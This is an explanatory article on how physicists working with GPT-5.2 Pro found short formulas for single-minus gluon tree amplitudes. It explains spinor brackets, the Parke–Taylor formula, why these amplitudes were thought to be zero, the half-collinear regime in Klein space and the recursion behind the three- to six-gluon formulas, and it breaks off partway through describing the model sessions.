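# How GPT-5.2 found a formula for single-minus gluon amplitudes from the cases of three to six gluons

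## What is a single-minus gluon amplitude, and why was it thought to be zero?

In February 2026, four theoretical physicists and OpenAI published a formula for the amplitude of an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Textbooks give this amplitude as zero, but the physicists had found that it can be nonzero when the gluons' momenta are specially aligned and either spacetime has two time dimensions or the momenta are complex numbers. They had computed it by hand for three to six gluons. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available language model, simplified those results and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model then found the same formula and a proof in about twelve hours. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that the group spent another week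 checking the solution by hand and writing the paper.

### Gluons, amplitudes and diagrams

Gluons bind quarks into protons and neutrons. Like photons, the particles of light, they have no mass. Photons barely interact with one another because they have no electric charge, but gluons carry the type of charge they respond to. Physicists call this charge colour, though it is unrelated to visible colour. Because gluons act on one another, a theory with no other particles, called (pure) Yang–Mills theory, still has interactions. No detector registers a lone gluon. Gluons stay bound inside protons and similar particles, and after a collision they appear only as jets, which are narrow sprays of other particles. Theorists can still compute how often jets appear by treating the gluons as if they were free, as Dixon explained in *Scattering amplitudes* (2011).

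Physicists compute a scattering amplitude for a given set of particles going in and coming out. The amplitude is a complex number whose squared size gives the probability of the event. Because complex numbers can cancel, two large contributions to an amplitude may add up to zero.

The usual way to get an amplitude is to draw Feynman diagrams, which Richard Feynman introduced in 1948. Weinzierl (2025), in *Feynman Diagrams*, gives the recipe: draw every diagram that connects the given particles, translate each one into a mathematical expression by fixed rules, and add the expressions up. For gluons the rules need only a few ingredients. A line inside the diagram that carries momentum q contributes a factor 1/q². A vertex where three gluons meet contributes one power of momentum, and a vertex where four meet contributes none. Each gluon that enters or leaves contributes a polarization vector,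 which records the direction in which its field oscillates. (The powers of momentum look like bookkeeping, but the whole argument for zero turns on them.)

Some diagrams contain closed loops. Each loop adds two powers of the coupling, the number that sets the strength of the force, so diagrams without loops dominate if the coupling is small. Physicists call these tree diagrams, because they branch without closing up, and call their sum the tree-level amplitude. This leading approximation is also much easier to compute, since each loop requires an integral while a tree needs only multiplication and addition. The textbook result that single-minus amplitudes are zero applies at tree level. Physicists already knew that loops generally make these amplitudes nonzero, as Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) note in the February preprint *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*.

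The "minus" in "single-minus" refers to a gluon's helicity, which is plus if its spin points along its direction of motion and minus if it points against it. A massive particle's helicity depends on the observer, since a fast enough observer could overtake the particle and see it moving the other way. Gluons are massless, so no observer can overtake one, and all observers agree on its helicity.

Theorists label all the gluons in an amplitude as outgoing, reversing the momentum and helicity label of any that are incoming. In this convention, a single-minus amplitude for n gluons has one gluon with minus helicity and n−1 with plus helicity.

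### How the diagrams multiply

For four gluons there are four tree diagrams. In three of them, one for each way to pair up the gluons, the pairs exchange a fifth gluon, and in the other all four gluons meet at a point, as *Pfaffian Diagrams for Gluon Tree Amplitudes* (2018) sets out. Five gluons need 25 diagrams, of which 15 have only three-gluon vertices and 10 have one four-gluon vertex. Six gluons need 220. *TASI Lectures on Scattering Amplitudes* (2017) derives these numbers by replacing every line and every vertex with the number one, so that solving the equations of the theory just counts the diagrams.

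Brandhuber, Plefka and Travaglini (2022), in *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes, Chapter 1*, list 2,485 diagrams for seven gluons, 10,525,900 for ten and 224,449,225 for eleven. The count grows faster than exponentially, because the factor by which each extra gluon multiplies it keeps rising. That factor is about 6 from four gluons to five, about 9 from five to six, and about 21 from ten to eleven.

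Theorists can tame this growth a good deal by separating the colours from everything else. Each gluon's colour corresponds to a matrix T, and the full tree amplitude splits into a sum over the ways of arranging the gluons in a circle:

full amplitude = gⁿ⁻² × sum over cyclic orderings of Tr(T₁T₂…Tₙ) × A(1, 2, …, n)

Here g is the coupling, and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of the product of the colour matrices in that order. The factor A is the colour-ordered amplitude, which depends on the gluons' momenta and helicities but not on their colours. The 2026 formula is for this amplitude. There are (n−1)! cyclic orderings, but given a general expression for one, relabelling the gluons gives the others.

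The only diagrams that contribute to a given ordering are those that one can draw on a page without crossing lines and with the gluons around the edge in that order. For four gluons in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the diagram that pairs 1 with 3 is excluded, leaving three diagrams. *From Feynman diagrams to the amplituhedron* (2024) gives the counts for five and six gluons as well.

| Gluons | All tree diagrams | Cyclic orderings | Diagrams for one ordering |
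|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 10 |
| 6 | 220 | 120 | 38 |

Guevara and colleagues write that the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with n, which is true of the full amplitude. The number for one colour ordering grows only exponentially, though that still makes the sum laborious by hand. *Color-flow decomposition of QCD amplitudes* draws this contrast explicitly, but accounts of the 2026 result tend to blur the two counts.

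The three-gluon vertex is also a sum of several terms, so even the three diagrams for four ordered gluons expand into 35 terms. A single diagram has no physical meaning, because its value depends on arbitrary choices whose effects cancel only in the sum of several diagrams. The intermediate steps therefore contain many terms that must cancel. Dixon (1996), in *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently*, warned students that intermediate expressions tend to be vastly more complicated than the final result, provided the final result is written in the right variables.

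### Spinors and brackets

The right variables are pairs of numbers called spinors. A gluon's energy E and momentum (x, y, z) are four numbers, but they are not independent, because a massless particle has E² = x² + y² + z². We can arrange them in a two-by-two matrix with rows (E − z, −x + iy) and (−x − iy, E + z). Its determinant is E² − x² − y² − z², which is zero. A non-zero two-by-two matrix with zero determinant is always the product of a column of two numbers and a row of two numbers. This column and row are the gluon's two spinors, written λ and λ̃. Together they determine its energy and momentum, and they satisfy the zero-mass condition automatically.

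Take a gluon with energy 5 and momentum (3, 0, 4), which is massless because 25 = 9 + 16. Its matrix has rows (1, −3) and (−3, 9), and this is the product of (1, −3) with itself, so both of its spinors are (1, −3). A second gluon with energy 1 and momentum (−1, 0, 0) has the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and both of its spinors are (1, 1). (The two spinors of a gluon coincide here only because the y-component of the momentum is zero. In general they are different.)

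For any two gluons i and j there are two natural ways to combine their spinors into a single number. The angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ uses the two λ's and the square bracket [ij] uses the two λ̃'s, by the same rule. If the two spinors are a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), the bracket is a₂b₁ − a₁b₂. For the two gluons above,

[12] = (−3)(1) − (1)(1) = −4,

and ⟨12⟩ is also −4. Their product is 16. That number has a physical meaning: it is the square of the pair's total energy minus the square of its total momentum, 6² − 2² − 0² − 4² = 16. The same relation holds for any pair of massless particles, so the brackets are in effect square roots of a quantity that physicists used all along. (Some authors define [ij] with the opposite sign, and then the relation picks up a minus.)

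Under this rule, swapping the gluons flips the bracket's sign, so [21] = 4. A bracket is zero exactly when one spinor is a multiple of the other, so the bracket of a spinor with itself is always zero.

### The Parke–Taylor formula

In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published a formula for the colour-ordered tree amplitude in which two gluons, call them r and s, have minus helicity and all the others have plus:

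A(1⁺, …, r⁻, …, s⁻, …, n⁺) = i ⟨rs⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⋯⟨n1⟩)

That is the complete answer for any number of gluons. The denominator has one bracket for each pair of neighbours around the circle, so adding another plus gluon adds one more bracket. For six gluons, the 38 diagrams, each with many terms, add up to a single fraction with six brackets in the denominator. For four gluons, with 1 and 2 as the minus pair, the size of the amplitude is the quantity just computed for gluons 1 and 2 divided by the same quantity for gluons 2 and 3.

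Physicists call these amplitudes maximally helicity violating, or MHV, because two minuses with any number of pluses seemed to be the most lopsided mixture that could occur.

When a sum of ten million diagrams reduces to one line, there ought to be a reason the terms cancel, but the diagrams don't show one. Brandhuber and colleagues describe two tasks that followed. One was to find variables that make the simplicity obvious from the start, and the other was to find symmetries or methods that explain it and yield further amplitudes without diagrams. Both searches succeeded. Edward Witten traced the formula's simplicity to the fact that these amplitudes lie on a straight line in Roger Penrose's twistor space, a different description of spacetime. Other theorists then learned to build more complicated amplitudes using the Parke–Taylor ones as parts. A later method, the BCFW recursion, builds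 every tree-level gluon amplitude from amplitudes for three gluons.

So a theorist who sees a long expression for a new gluon amplitude has good reason to suspect that a short one exists. In comments OpenAI published with its announcement, Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study said that textbook methods often give terribly complicated expressions for things that turn out to be very simple, and that the simple formulas then lead physicists to new structures. He added that finding such formulas "has always been fiddly" and that he had long thought computers might be able to do it.

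The 2026 formula is for amplitudes with one minus gluon, for which the accepted answer was zero. The Parke–Taylor formula, from 1986, is for amplitudes with two. Some commenters online confused them when the news came out and concluded that GPT-5.2 had rediscovered a forty-year-old result. The confusion is understandable, since both are short formulas for gluon amplitudes with nearly all helicities equal. Guevara and colleagues discuss Parke and Taylor's paper on their first page, as the leading example of the kind of simplification they were looking for.

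### The textbook argument for zero

The argument starts from a freedom in the polarization vectors. A gluon's polarization vector has to be perpendicular to its momentum, but this does not fix it completely: one can add any multiple of the momentum to it and the amplitude stays the same. In the language of spinors this freedom takes the form of a reference spinor, which the person doing the calculation may pick at will as long as it is not a multiple of the gluon's own. Let gluon 1 be the minus gluon and let a stand for any of the plus gluons. With a reference spinor q for all the plus gluons and another, q̃, for the minus gluon, the polarization vectors are, up to a constant,

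ε⁺(a) = q λ̃(a) / ⟨qa⟩ and ε⁻(1) = λ(1) q̃ / [q̃1].

Each is a product of two spinors, like a momentum. The dot product of two such vectors is again, up to a constant, the angle bracket of their first spinors times the square bracket of their second spinors.

For two plus gluons a and b, this gives ⟨qq⟩[ab] in the numerator. Since ⟨qq⟩ is the bracket of a spinor with itself, the product is zero for any q. For the minus gluon and a plus gluon a, the numerator is ⟨1q⟩[q̃a], which is not zero in general. But q is free, and for generic momenta we can choose it to be λ(1), the minus gluon's spinor. Then ⟨1q⟩ becomes ⟨11⟩, which is zero. This single choice makes all the polarization vectors in the amplitude orthogonal to each other.

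An amplitude is a number, so the polarization vectors and momenta in each term must be paired in dot products. A polarization vector can pair with another polarization vector or with a momentum in the numerator. Those momenta come only from three-gluon vertices, each of which contributes one.

A tree diagram with n external gluons has at most n − 2 three-gluon vertices. To see why, suppose it has V of them and no four-gluon vertices. Three lines end at each vertex, so there are 3V line ends. The external gluons account for n of these, and the tree's V − 1 internal lines account for two each. So 3V = n + 2(V − 1), which gives V = n − 2. A four-gluon vertex takes the place of two three-gluon vertices, which lowers their number, and it contributes no factor of momentum.

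Every term in the amplitude therefore contains n polarization vectors and at most n − 2 momenta for them to pair with. At least two polarization vectors are left over and have to pair with each other, and their dot product is zero. For six gluons there are six polarization vectors and at most four momenta, so with this choice of q each of the 38 diagrams is zero on its own, without any cancellation between diagrams.

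The same reasoning shows that the amplitude is zero when all the gluons are plus, and any choice of q works in that case. The reasoning fails with two minus gluons. Choosing q = λ(1) makes the first minus gluon's polarization vector orthogonal to those of all the plus gluons, but the second minus gluon's vector still has non-zero dot products with them. One such product uses two polarization vectors, and the n − 2 momenta are exactly enough to pair with the remaining n − 2. The argument therefore doesn't force the Parke–Taylor amplitude to be zero, which is why it came to be regarded as the first non-zero case.

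A second argument, from supersymmetry, probably did as much as the counting argument to convince physicists that the amplitude was zero. Supersymmetry is a hypothetical symmetry that gives each gluon partner particles with a different spin. In a supersymmetric theory, relations between amplitudes known since the 1970s (supersymmetric Ward identities) require the all-plus and single-minus amplitudes to be zero. Nobody has observed such partners, but this makes no difference at tree level, because a tree diagram whose external particles are all gluons can't contain the partners as internal particles. Gluon amplitudes at tree level are therefore the same whether or not the theory has supersymmetry. Dixon's 2011 review and *A First Course on Twistors, Integrability and Gluon Scattering Amplitudes* (2010) both give this as the reason for the zero.

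Treating single-minus amplitudes as zero simplified calculations. In his 1995 lectures, Dixon told students that symmetry reduces the many colour-ordered tree amplitudes for five gluons to four: all plus, one minus, two adjacent minuses, and two non-adjacent minuses. The first two vanish and a simple relation connects the last two, so only one needs to be calculated.

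## What had the physicists worked out before they used GPT-5.2?

The argument that the amplitude is zero depends on choosing λ(1), the spinor of the minus gluon, as the reference spinor q for the plus gluons. Roughly a year before the preprint, Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study, David Skinner of the University of Cambridge and Andrew Strominger of Harvard noticed that this choice is impossible for some momenta. Guevara then calculated the amplitude for those momenta by hand, for up to six gluons. His answers were correct but very long, and the three could not find a short formula for them.

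### Where the argument for zero fails

The polarization vector of a plus gluon a is q λ̃(a) / ⟨qa⟩, where q is the reference spinor. This spinor cannot be a multiple of λ(a), because ⟨qa⟩ would then be zero and the vector infinite. The choice q = λ(1) therefore fails when ⟨1a⟩ = 0, since λ(1) is then a multiple of λ(a).

Picking a different q doesn't help. The dot product of the minus gluon's polarization vector with a plus gluon's contains the factor ⟨1q⟩, which is zero only if q is a multiple of λ(1). But if it is, a polarization vector is infinite. With any other q, the dot products that had to be zero aren't, and one non-zero dot product is enough to make the counting argument fail, as it does when there are two minus gluons.

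The supersymmetry argument has the same gap. The relation behind it amounts to

⟨1a⟩ × amplitude = 0,

and to conclude that the amplitude is zero one has to divide by ⟨1a⟩.

This removes the reason for thinking the amplitude is zero at certain special momenta, but showing that it is non-zero there still takes a calculation. The textbook argument fails if even one ⟨1a⟩ is zero, but Guevara and colleagues report, using induction on the number of gluons, that the amplitude can be non-zero only where every angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ is zero. They call this the half-collinear regime. In it, all the λ's are multiples of a single spinor, while the λ̃'s need not be. (If they were, all the momenta would be parallel, or fully collinear.) The group's follow-up paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), uses the same gap in the argument to study gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of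 gravity.

### Why two time dimensions

For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, the half-collinear regime contains only parallel gluons. The matrix that holds a massless particle's energy and momentum has rows (E − z, −x + iy) and (−x − iy, E + z), so its two off-diagonal entries are complex conjugates of each other. Witten notes in *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space* (2003) that λ̃ must then be the complex conjugate of λ, up to a sign that depends on whether the energy is positive or negative. The square bracket [ij] is therefore the complex conjugate of ⟨ij⟩, again up to a sign, so if one is zero, the other is too.

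Now suppose that the y-direction is a second time instead of a third dimension of space. If w is the momentum component along it, a massless particle has E² + w² = x² + z², and the rows of the matrix become

(E − z, w − x) and (−w − x, E + z).

All four entries are now real and can take any real values. The spinors λ and λ̃ can therefore be any pairs of real numbers, with no relation between them. Physicists call a spacetime with two time and two space dimensions Klein space.

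For example, give two gluons the same λ = (1, 0) and let their λ̃'s be (2, 4) and (2, 6). Then ⟨12⟩ = 0, but

[12] = (4)(2) − (2)(6) = −4.

The matrices give momenta (E, w, x, z) = (1, 2, −2, −1) for the first gluon and (1, 3, −3, −1) for the second. These momenta are not parallel, but their sum, (2, 5, −5, −2), is also massless because 2² + 5² = 5² + 2². In ordinary spacetime, the sum of two massless particles' momenta is massless only if the two are parallel.

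The same holds for any number of half-collinear gluons. Their momenta add up to the shared λ times the sum of their λ̃'s, which is also a product of two spinors and therefore massless. A group of half-collinear gluons can thus take the place of a single gluon, and the physicists' procedure for computing the amplitude relies on this.

Theorists have used Klein space for decades because real spinors are convenient, not because they think the world has two time dimensions. Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich, in *On the Tree-Level S-Matrix of Yang-Mills Theory* (2004), adopt it "for simplicity" and remark that carrying the results back to ordinary spacetime is straightforward. That is true of the Parke–Taylor formula, which is the same fraction of brackets in both spacetimes, but there is no obvious way to do it for an amplitude that exists only where ⟨ij⟩ is zero and [ij] isn't.

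Complex momenta also leave λ and λ̃ independent, so the half-collinear regime makes sense for them too. Guevara and colleagues did their calculation in Klein space, but they say in a footnote to the preprint that they believe the amplitudes also exist for complex momenta, and that it would be interesting to understand how the two cases connect.

### Earlier hints

Physicists already knew of a non-zero single-minus amplitude for three gluons. If three massless momenta add up to zero, the sum of any two is minus the third and is therefore massless. This means that ⟨12⟩[12] = 0, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Either all three angle brackets vanish or all three square brackets do. When the angle brackets vanish and the square brackets don't, the three gluons are half-collinear without any further condition on their momenta.

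The amplitude for one minus gluon and two plus gluons is the mirror image of the one for two minuses and a plus. It follows from the Parke–Taylor formula if one exchanges the helicities and puts square brackets in place of angle brackets. Up to a constant, it is

[23]⁴ / ([12][23][31]).

Witten allowed for this exception, writing that amplitudes with one opposite helicity vanish "for n > 3". With four or more gluons, momentum conservation no longer forces the λ's to line up, so alignment becomes an extra condition that gluons with randomly chosen momenta would never satisfy. That is probably why the three-gluon case looked like an oddity rather than the first member of a family.

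The second hint comes from the same paper by Witten, who proposed that a gluon amplitude is non-zero only if the points that represent the gluons in twistor space lie on a curve of a particular degree. According to lecture slides by David Kosower, the degree is the number of gluons with minus helicity plus the number of loops, minus one. At tree level, where there are no loops, two gluons with minus helicity give degree 1, the straight line behind the Parke–Taylor formula, and one gives degree 0, a single point.

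Roiban and colleagues turned Witten's proposal into an explicit formula for tree amplitudes, a sum over curves of degree 1 and higher. The sum excludes degree 0, but setting the degree to zero in the equations that tie each gluon's λ to the curve forces every λ to be a multiple of one fixed spinor, which is the half-collinear regime. Guevara and colleagues cite both papers for the observation that single-minus amplitudes lie at a point in twistor space, so others had already suspected where these amplitudes could be non-zero, though that suspicion didn't give their values.

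In his comments for OpenAI, Arkani-Hamed said he had first run into these "highly degenerate scattering processes" about fifteen years earlier and had been curious about them ever since. Nothing in his comments suggests that he had calculated the amplitudes.

### An amplitude made of spikes

Physicists get measurable quantities from amplitudes by integrating over ranges of momenta. A finite value on a slice as thin as the half-collinear regime would contribute nothing to such an integral. The amplitude instead has a delta function there, δ(x), which is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it has an infinitely narrow and tall spike with a fixed area. The supersymmetric relation allows this because x times δ(x) is zero even though δ(x) isn't.

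The spikes come from the internal lines of the diagrams. The factor 1/q² for a line with momentum q is undefined at q² = 0, so the standard rules add a tiny imaginary number to the denominator and use 1/(q² + iε). Consider the sum

1/(x + iε) + 1/(−x + iε).

Once ε is negligible, the two terms cancel for any x other than zero. They leave a spike at x = 0, so their sum is −iδ(x), where δ(x) has area 2π, as in the preprint. The cancellation away from x = 0 is analogous to the textbook result of zero, and the spike to the nonzero single-minus amplitude.

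More generally, take two terms a₁/(b₂ + iε) and a₂/(b₁ + iε), and impose the condition a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0. Away from b₁ = b₂ = 0 their sum is zero. At that point there is a spike whose coefficient is

−(i/2) (sg a₁ + sg a₂),

where sg is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If a₁ and a₂ have opposite signs, there is no spike at all. In the gluon calculation the b's are the squared momenta of pairs of neighbouring gluons, which vanish when the angle brackets do, and the a's are products of square brackets. The sizes of the square brackets drop out, and only their signs are left.

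A single factor from the diagrams shows the same thing:

[12] / (⟨12⟩[12] + iε) = 1 / (⟨12⟩ + iε/[12]).

Because ε is arbitrarily small, dividing it by a positive number makes no difference, but dividing it by a negative number moves the singularity to the other side of the real line.

So the single-minus amplitude splits into spikes, which are the same for every set of half-collinear momenta, and a coefficient that depends on the signs of square brackets. Guevara and colleagues call the coefficient the stripped amplitude and write it with a list of gluons as the subscript. If each λ has 1 as its first entry, then

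amplitude = i²⁻ⁿ × A₁₂…ₙ × δ(⟨12⟩) δ(⟨13⟩) ⋯ δ(⟨1n⟩) × δ²(λ̃₁ + λ̃₂ + … + λ̃ₙ).

The first set of delta functions puts the gluons in the half-collinear regime. The last one is what remains of momentum conservation there: because all the gluons share one λ, their momenta add up to zero only if their λ̃'s do. (One can also rescale each λ and shrink the matching λ̃ to compensate. A prefactor then appears, and each λ̃ in the last delta function gets a weight ⟨ri⟩, where r is any fixed spinor that isn't a multiple of the λ's. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) writes momentum conservation in this form.)

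Counting δ² as two, there are n + 1 delta functions. Four of them appear in every amplitude, one for each component of energy and momentum, though physicists usually leave them out. For three gluons, n + 1 is four, so there are no extra delta functions. Four gluons have one extra, and six gluons have three extra.

The known three-gluon amplitude is also a good test of the idea that only signs matter. The λ̃'s add up to zero, so [12], [23] and [31] are all equal, and the fraction [23]⁴ / ([12][23][31]) reduces to [23]. Rewriting the usual four delta functions in terms of ⟨12⟩, ⟨13⟩ and the sum of the λ̃'s divides this by the absolute value of [23], just as δ(2x) is half of δ(x). The stripped amplitude for three gluons is therefore the sign of [23], which is +1 or −1.

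### The recursion

To get beyond three gluons, the physicists started from a method that Frits Berends and Walter Giele published in 1988. It organizes the Feynman diagrams so that one never has to draw them. Let F(1…m) be the sum of all diagrams in which gluons 1 to m, in that order, merge into a single line. The last merger must join a line made from gluons 1 to j with a line made from gluons j + 1 to m, for some j, so F for a long list follows from F for shorter ones. When all the merging gluons are plus, the rule is

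F(1…m) = 1/(p² + iε) × sum over j of [1…j, j+1…m] F(1…j) F(j+1…m).

Here p is the total momentum, and the square bracket combines the sum of the first j λ̃'s with the sum of the rest. For a single gluon F is 1. To turn F into an amplitude, one makes the final line massless too and removes its factor of 1/p². (This rule is also the equation of motion of self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a restricted version of the full theory whose tree amplitudes had seemed too trivial to match its rich set of classical solutions.)

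Guevara and colleagues solved this rule in the half-collinear regime, where everything reduces to signs. Their solution uses ways of cutting an ordered list of gluons into blocks. For example, the list 1, 2, 3 has four: 1|2|3, 12|3, 1|23 and 123. Each block counts as one massless particle whose λ̃ is the sum of the λ̃'s of the gluons in it.

Two functions, V and V̄, say how a row of blocks S₁, S₂, …, S_A fits together:

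V = product over k of sg[S_k, S_k₊₁] × Θ( −[S₁…S_k, S_k₊₁…S_A] / [S_k, S_k₊₁] )

V̄ = the same product without the minus sign inside Θ.

The step function Θ is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one, and k runs over the cuts between neighbouring blocks. Each cut has two brackets, one of the blocks on either side of it and one of everything to its left with everything to its right. V̄ is non-zero only if the two brackets have the same sign at every cut, and V only if they have opposite signs at every cut. Whichever is non-zero equals the product of the signs of the brackets between neighbouring blocks. A single block has no cuts, and both V and V̄ are 1.

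The next ingredient is the preamplitude Ā, a number for each block. It is 1 for a block of one gluon and 0 for a block of two. For a longer block, one cuts it into three or more smaller blocks in every possible way and adds up

Ā(S) = −sum of V(S₁, …, S_A) × Ā(S₁) ⋯ Ā(S_A).

Finally, the stripped amplitude for n gluons comes from all the ways of cutting the list 1, …, n − 1:

A₁₂…ₙ = sum of (V̄ − V)(S₁, …, S_A) × Ā(S₁) ⋯ Ā(S_A).

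Gluon n is missing from the list because momentum conservation fixes its λ̃. (The preprint's main text leaves out gluon 1 instead and its appendix leaves out gluon n. The amplitude is the same if one rotates the labels around the circle, so it makes no difference.)

For three gluons the list is 1, 2, and there are two ways to cut it. The single block 12 has preamplitude 0 and contributes nothing. For 1|2 there is one cut, and the two brackets to compare are both [12], so they have the same sign. V is therefore 0, V̄ is sg₁₂, and

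A₁₂₃ = sg₁₂.

This agrees with the value from the known amplitude. For example, the λ̃'s (−2, −3), (1, 1) and (1, 2) sum to zero and give [12] = [23] = [31] = −1, so A₁₂₃ = −1. Exchanging gluons 2 and 3 changes the amplitude to +1.

### The formulas for four, five and six gluons

With four gluons the list is 1, 2, 3. Cutting it as 12|3 or 1|23 gives nothing, since a block of two has preamplitude 0, and leaving it whole gives nothing because V̄ − V is 1 − 1. That leaves 1|2|3. Writing Θ(x) as (1 + sg x)/2 turns the two functions into

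V̄ = ¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₂₃ + sg₁₂,₃)

V = ¼ (sg₁₂ − sg₁,₂₃)(sg₂₃ − sg₁₂,₃),

where sg₁,₂₃ is the sign of the bracket of λ̃₁ with λ̃₂ + λ̃₃. Subtracting removes half of the terms. Momentum conservation then simplifies the signs that involve sums. Because λ̃₁ + λ̃₂ = −λ̃₃ − λ̃₄, the bracket [12, 3] is the same as [34], and similarly [1, 23] is the same as [41]. The result is

A₁₂₃₄ = ½ (sg₁₂ sg₃₄ + sg₂₃ sg₄₁).

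If four gluons have the λ̃'s (−3, −5), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 3), which add up to zero, then [12] = −5, [23] = −2, [34] = −1 and [41] = −4. All four signs are minus, so both products of signs are +1 and the stripped amplitude is 1. Exchanging the λ̃'s of gluons 3 and 4 changes [34] to +1 and leaves the other three brackets negative, so the stripped amplitude becomes 0. If the exchange is gradual, the amplitude stays at 1 until [34] passes through zero, then jumps to 0. For any number of gluons, the half-collinear regime divides in this way into chambers, and the stripped amplitude is a constant integer within each one. The walls between chambers are where the bracket of one sum of λ̃'s with another is zero.

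One way to check these values is to suppose that one of the particles is a photon. Gluons don't interact with photons, so the amplitudes for all the photon's possible positions in the ordering must add up to zero. For four particles this requires A₁₂₃₄ + A₁₃₄₂ + A₁₄₂₃ = 0, and for the first set of λ̃'s above the three values are 1, 0 and −1. Guevara and colleagues report that they verified this property and several others that tree amplitudes must have by explicit calculation, and that none of them is evident from the recursion. The four-gluon result also has outside support from *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026), which starts from a calculation in anti-de Sitter space, a type of curved spacetime, and extracts the part that corresponds to flat spacetime. That part is zero for generic momenta and singular when all the ⟨ij⟩ vanish. Applying the iε rule to the singularity gives exactly the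 four-gluon amplitude of Guevara and colleagues.

With five gluons, blocks of three begin to matter. Three ways of cutting the list 1, 2, 3, 4 contribute: 1|2|3|4, 123|4 and 1|234. Multiplying everything out gives twelve products of signs. Four of them cancel in pairs, and the other eight make up the answer:

A₁₂₃₄₅ = ¼ [ sg₅₁ sg₃₄ sg₂,₃₄ + sg₅₁ sg₂₃ sg₂₃,₄ − sg₅₁ sg₂,₃₄ sg₂₃,₄
 + sg₄₅ sg₂₃ sg₁,₂₃ + sg₄₅ sg₁₂ sg₁₂,₃ − sg₄₅ sg₁,₂₃ sg₁₂,₃
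 + sg₅₁ sg₄₅ sg₁₂,₃₄ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄ sg₁₂,₃₄ ]

Momentum conservation can no longer remove every sign that involves a sum of λ̃'s. For example, it turns [123, 4] into [45], but it can't simplify [12, 34].

The six-gluon formula has 32 terms, each a product of four signs, and an overall factor of ⅛. It takes up eight lines in the source text of the preprint, which OpenAI (2026) released as part of a ChatGPT transcript. The sentence directly below the formula is "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!"

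| Gluons | Cuttings that contribute | Products before cancellation | Terms in the formula | Signs in each term | Overall factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ½ |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 3 | ¼ |
| 6 | 6 | 48 | 32 | 4 | ⅛ |

In *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026), an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Alex Lupsasca, the fourth physicist on the preprint, said that the number of terms grows factorially. That fits the full set of Feynman diagrams, but the number for a single colour ordering grows more slowly. Even this slower growth is fast enough to be a problem. Nobody in the group had worked out the formula for seven gluons, which Lupsasca guessed would be "disgusting".

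### A year without a short formula

Lupsasca said that Guevara did most of the hard work on these formulas and called him the unsung hero of the story. Guevara was a junior fellow at Harvard from 2020 to 2024 and worked with Strominger there. According to Lupsasca, the three physicists spent about a year looking for a one-line counterpart of the Parke–Taylor formula that would hold for any number of gluons.

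The physicists had some reason to expect a simpler formula, because the sums for two minus gluons simplify. Single-minus amplitudes ought to be simpler still, since textbooks had described them as zero. The six-gluon formula also suggests a simplification. It adds up 32 numbers, each +1 or −1, and divides by 8, and the result is always a whole number. The signs of the 32 terms therefore can't be independent, so there must be relations among them that the long formula doesn't show. None of this is proof. As Lupsasca said, physicists never know in advance whether an expression will simplify, so they have to believe that it will in order to put in the work.

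This is hard to do by hand because the signs of two numbers don't always determine the sign of their sum. If a and b are both positive, so is a + b, but if one is positive and the other negative, the sign of the sum depends on their sizes. Relations between sg₁₂, sg₁₃ and sg₁,₂₃ therefore hold in some chambers and fail in others. To simplify the formula, one has to choose which chambers to look at or find an identity that holds in all of them.

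In the spring of 2025 the physicists gave Guevara's expression to ChatGPT. "It just fumbled," Strominger told the Harvard Gazette. The model must have been from a generation before GPT-5, which came out that August. The article doesn't identify the model or describe the prompt, so we can't carefully compare this attempt with what happened later.

Strominger usually works on three or four problems at once and makes steady progress on them, but he had stalled on this one. He told the Gazette that he and his colleagues might have found a clever trick the next day, or might never have found it.

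Lupsasca had been Strominger's doctoral student. He joined OpenAI in October 2025, on leave from Vanderbilt University, and invited Strominger to visit and try one of his own problems on the company's models. Strominger chose the gluon amplitudes because a serious joint effort had failed to solve them, and because the three understood them well enough to state the question precisely. The physicists could also test any short formula a model proposed, because the recursion already gave the right answer, though clumsily, for any set of half-collinear momenta. Neither man expected a breakthrough. Lupsasca thought the model would probably make mistakes on the problem, and that he could use them to improve its reasoning about physics.

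## How did GPT-5.2 Pro simplify the formulas for three to six gluons?

The group started on the problem about a week before Strominger was due to visit OpenAI, and according to Lupsasca they had a formula before he got off the plane. GPT-5.2 Pro's short versions of Guevara's formulas hold only in one part of the half-collinear regime, called R₁, where a sum of 32 terms becomes a product of four factors.

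### The sessions

OpenAI has not published the chats. The preprint, the announcement and a thread Lupsasca posted on X all omit the prompts and the model's output, as a former amplitudes researcher complained in 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026). Lupsasca gave the fullest account on the Latent Space podcast, in an episode recorded about a month after the preprint and released in May 2026.

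By his account, the four physicists ran many chats and compared notes, and the model worked for about twenty minutes before each answer. They first pasted in the five-gluon formula and asked whether the model could simplify it. The model identified a special region of momenta in which the eight terms reduce to a product of three factors. At some point it also reported that it had written a Python program and gone through all 5,000 possibilities. The physicists then gave it the six-gluon formula, which it simplified to a product of four factors.

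It isn't clear what the 5,000 possibilities were. The most obvious candidate is the patterns of plus and minus in the long five-gluon formula, but its ten different signs allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Still, going through cases makes sense here, because a given number of gluons allows only finitely many combinations of signs. If a program finds that two formulas agree in every chamber, that proves they are equal for that number of gluons. Agreement in only a sample of chambers is good evidence but not proof. A commenter on Hacker News made a similar point, that language models are relentless at problems with testable answers, and that this problem had them, at least for small numbers of gluons.

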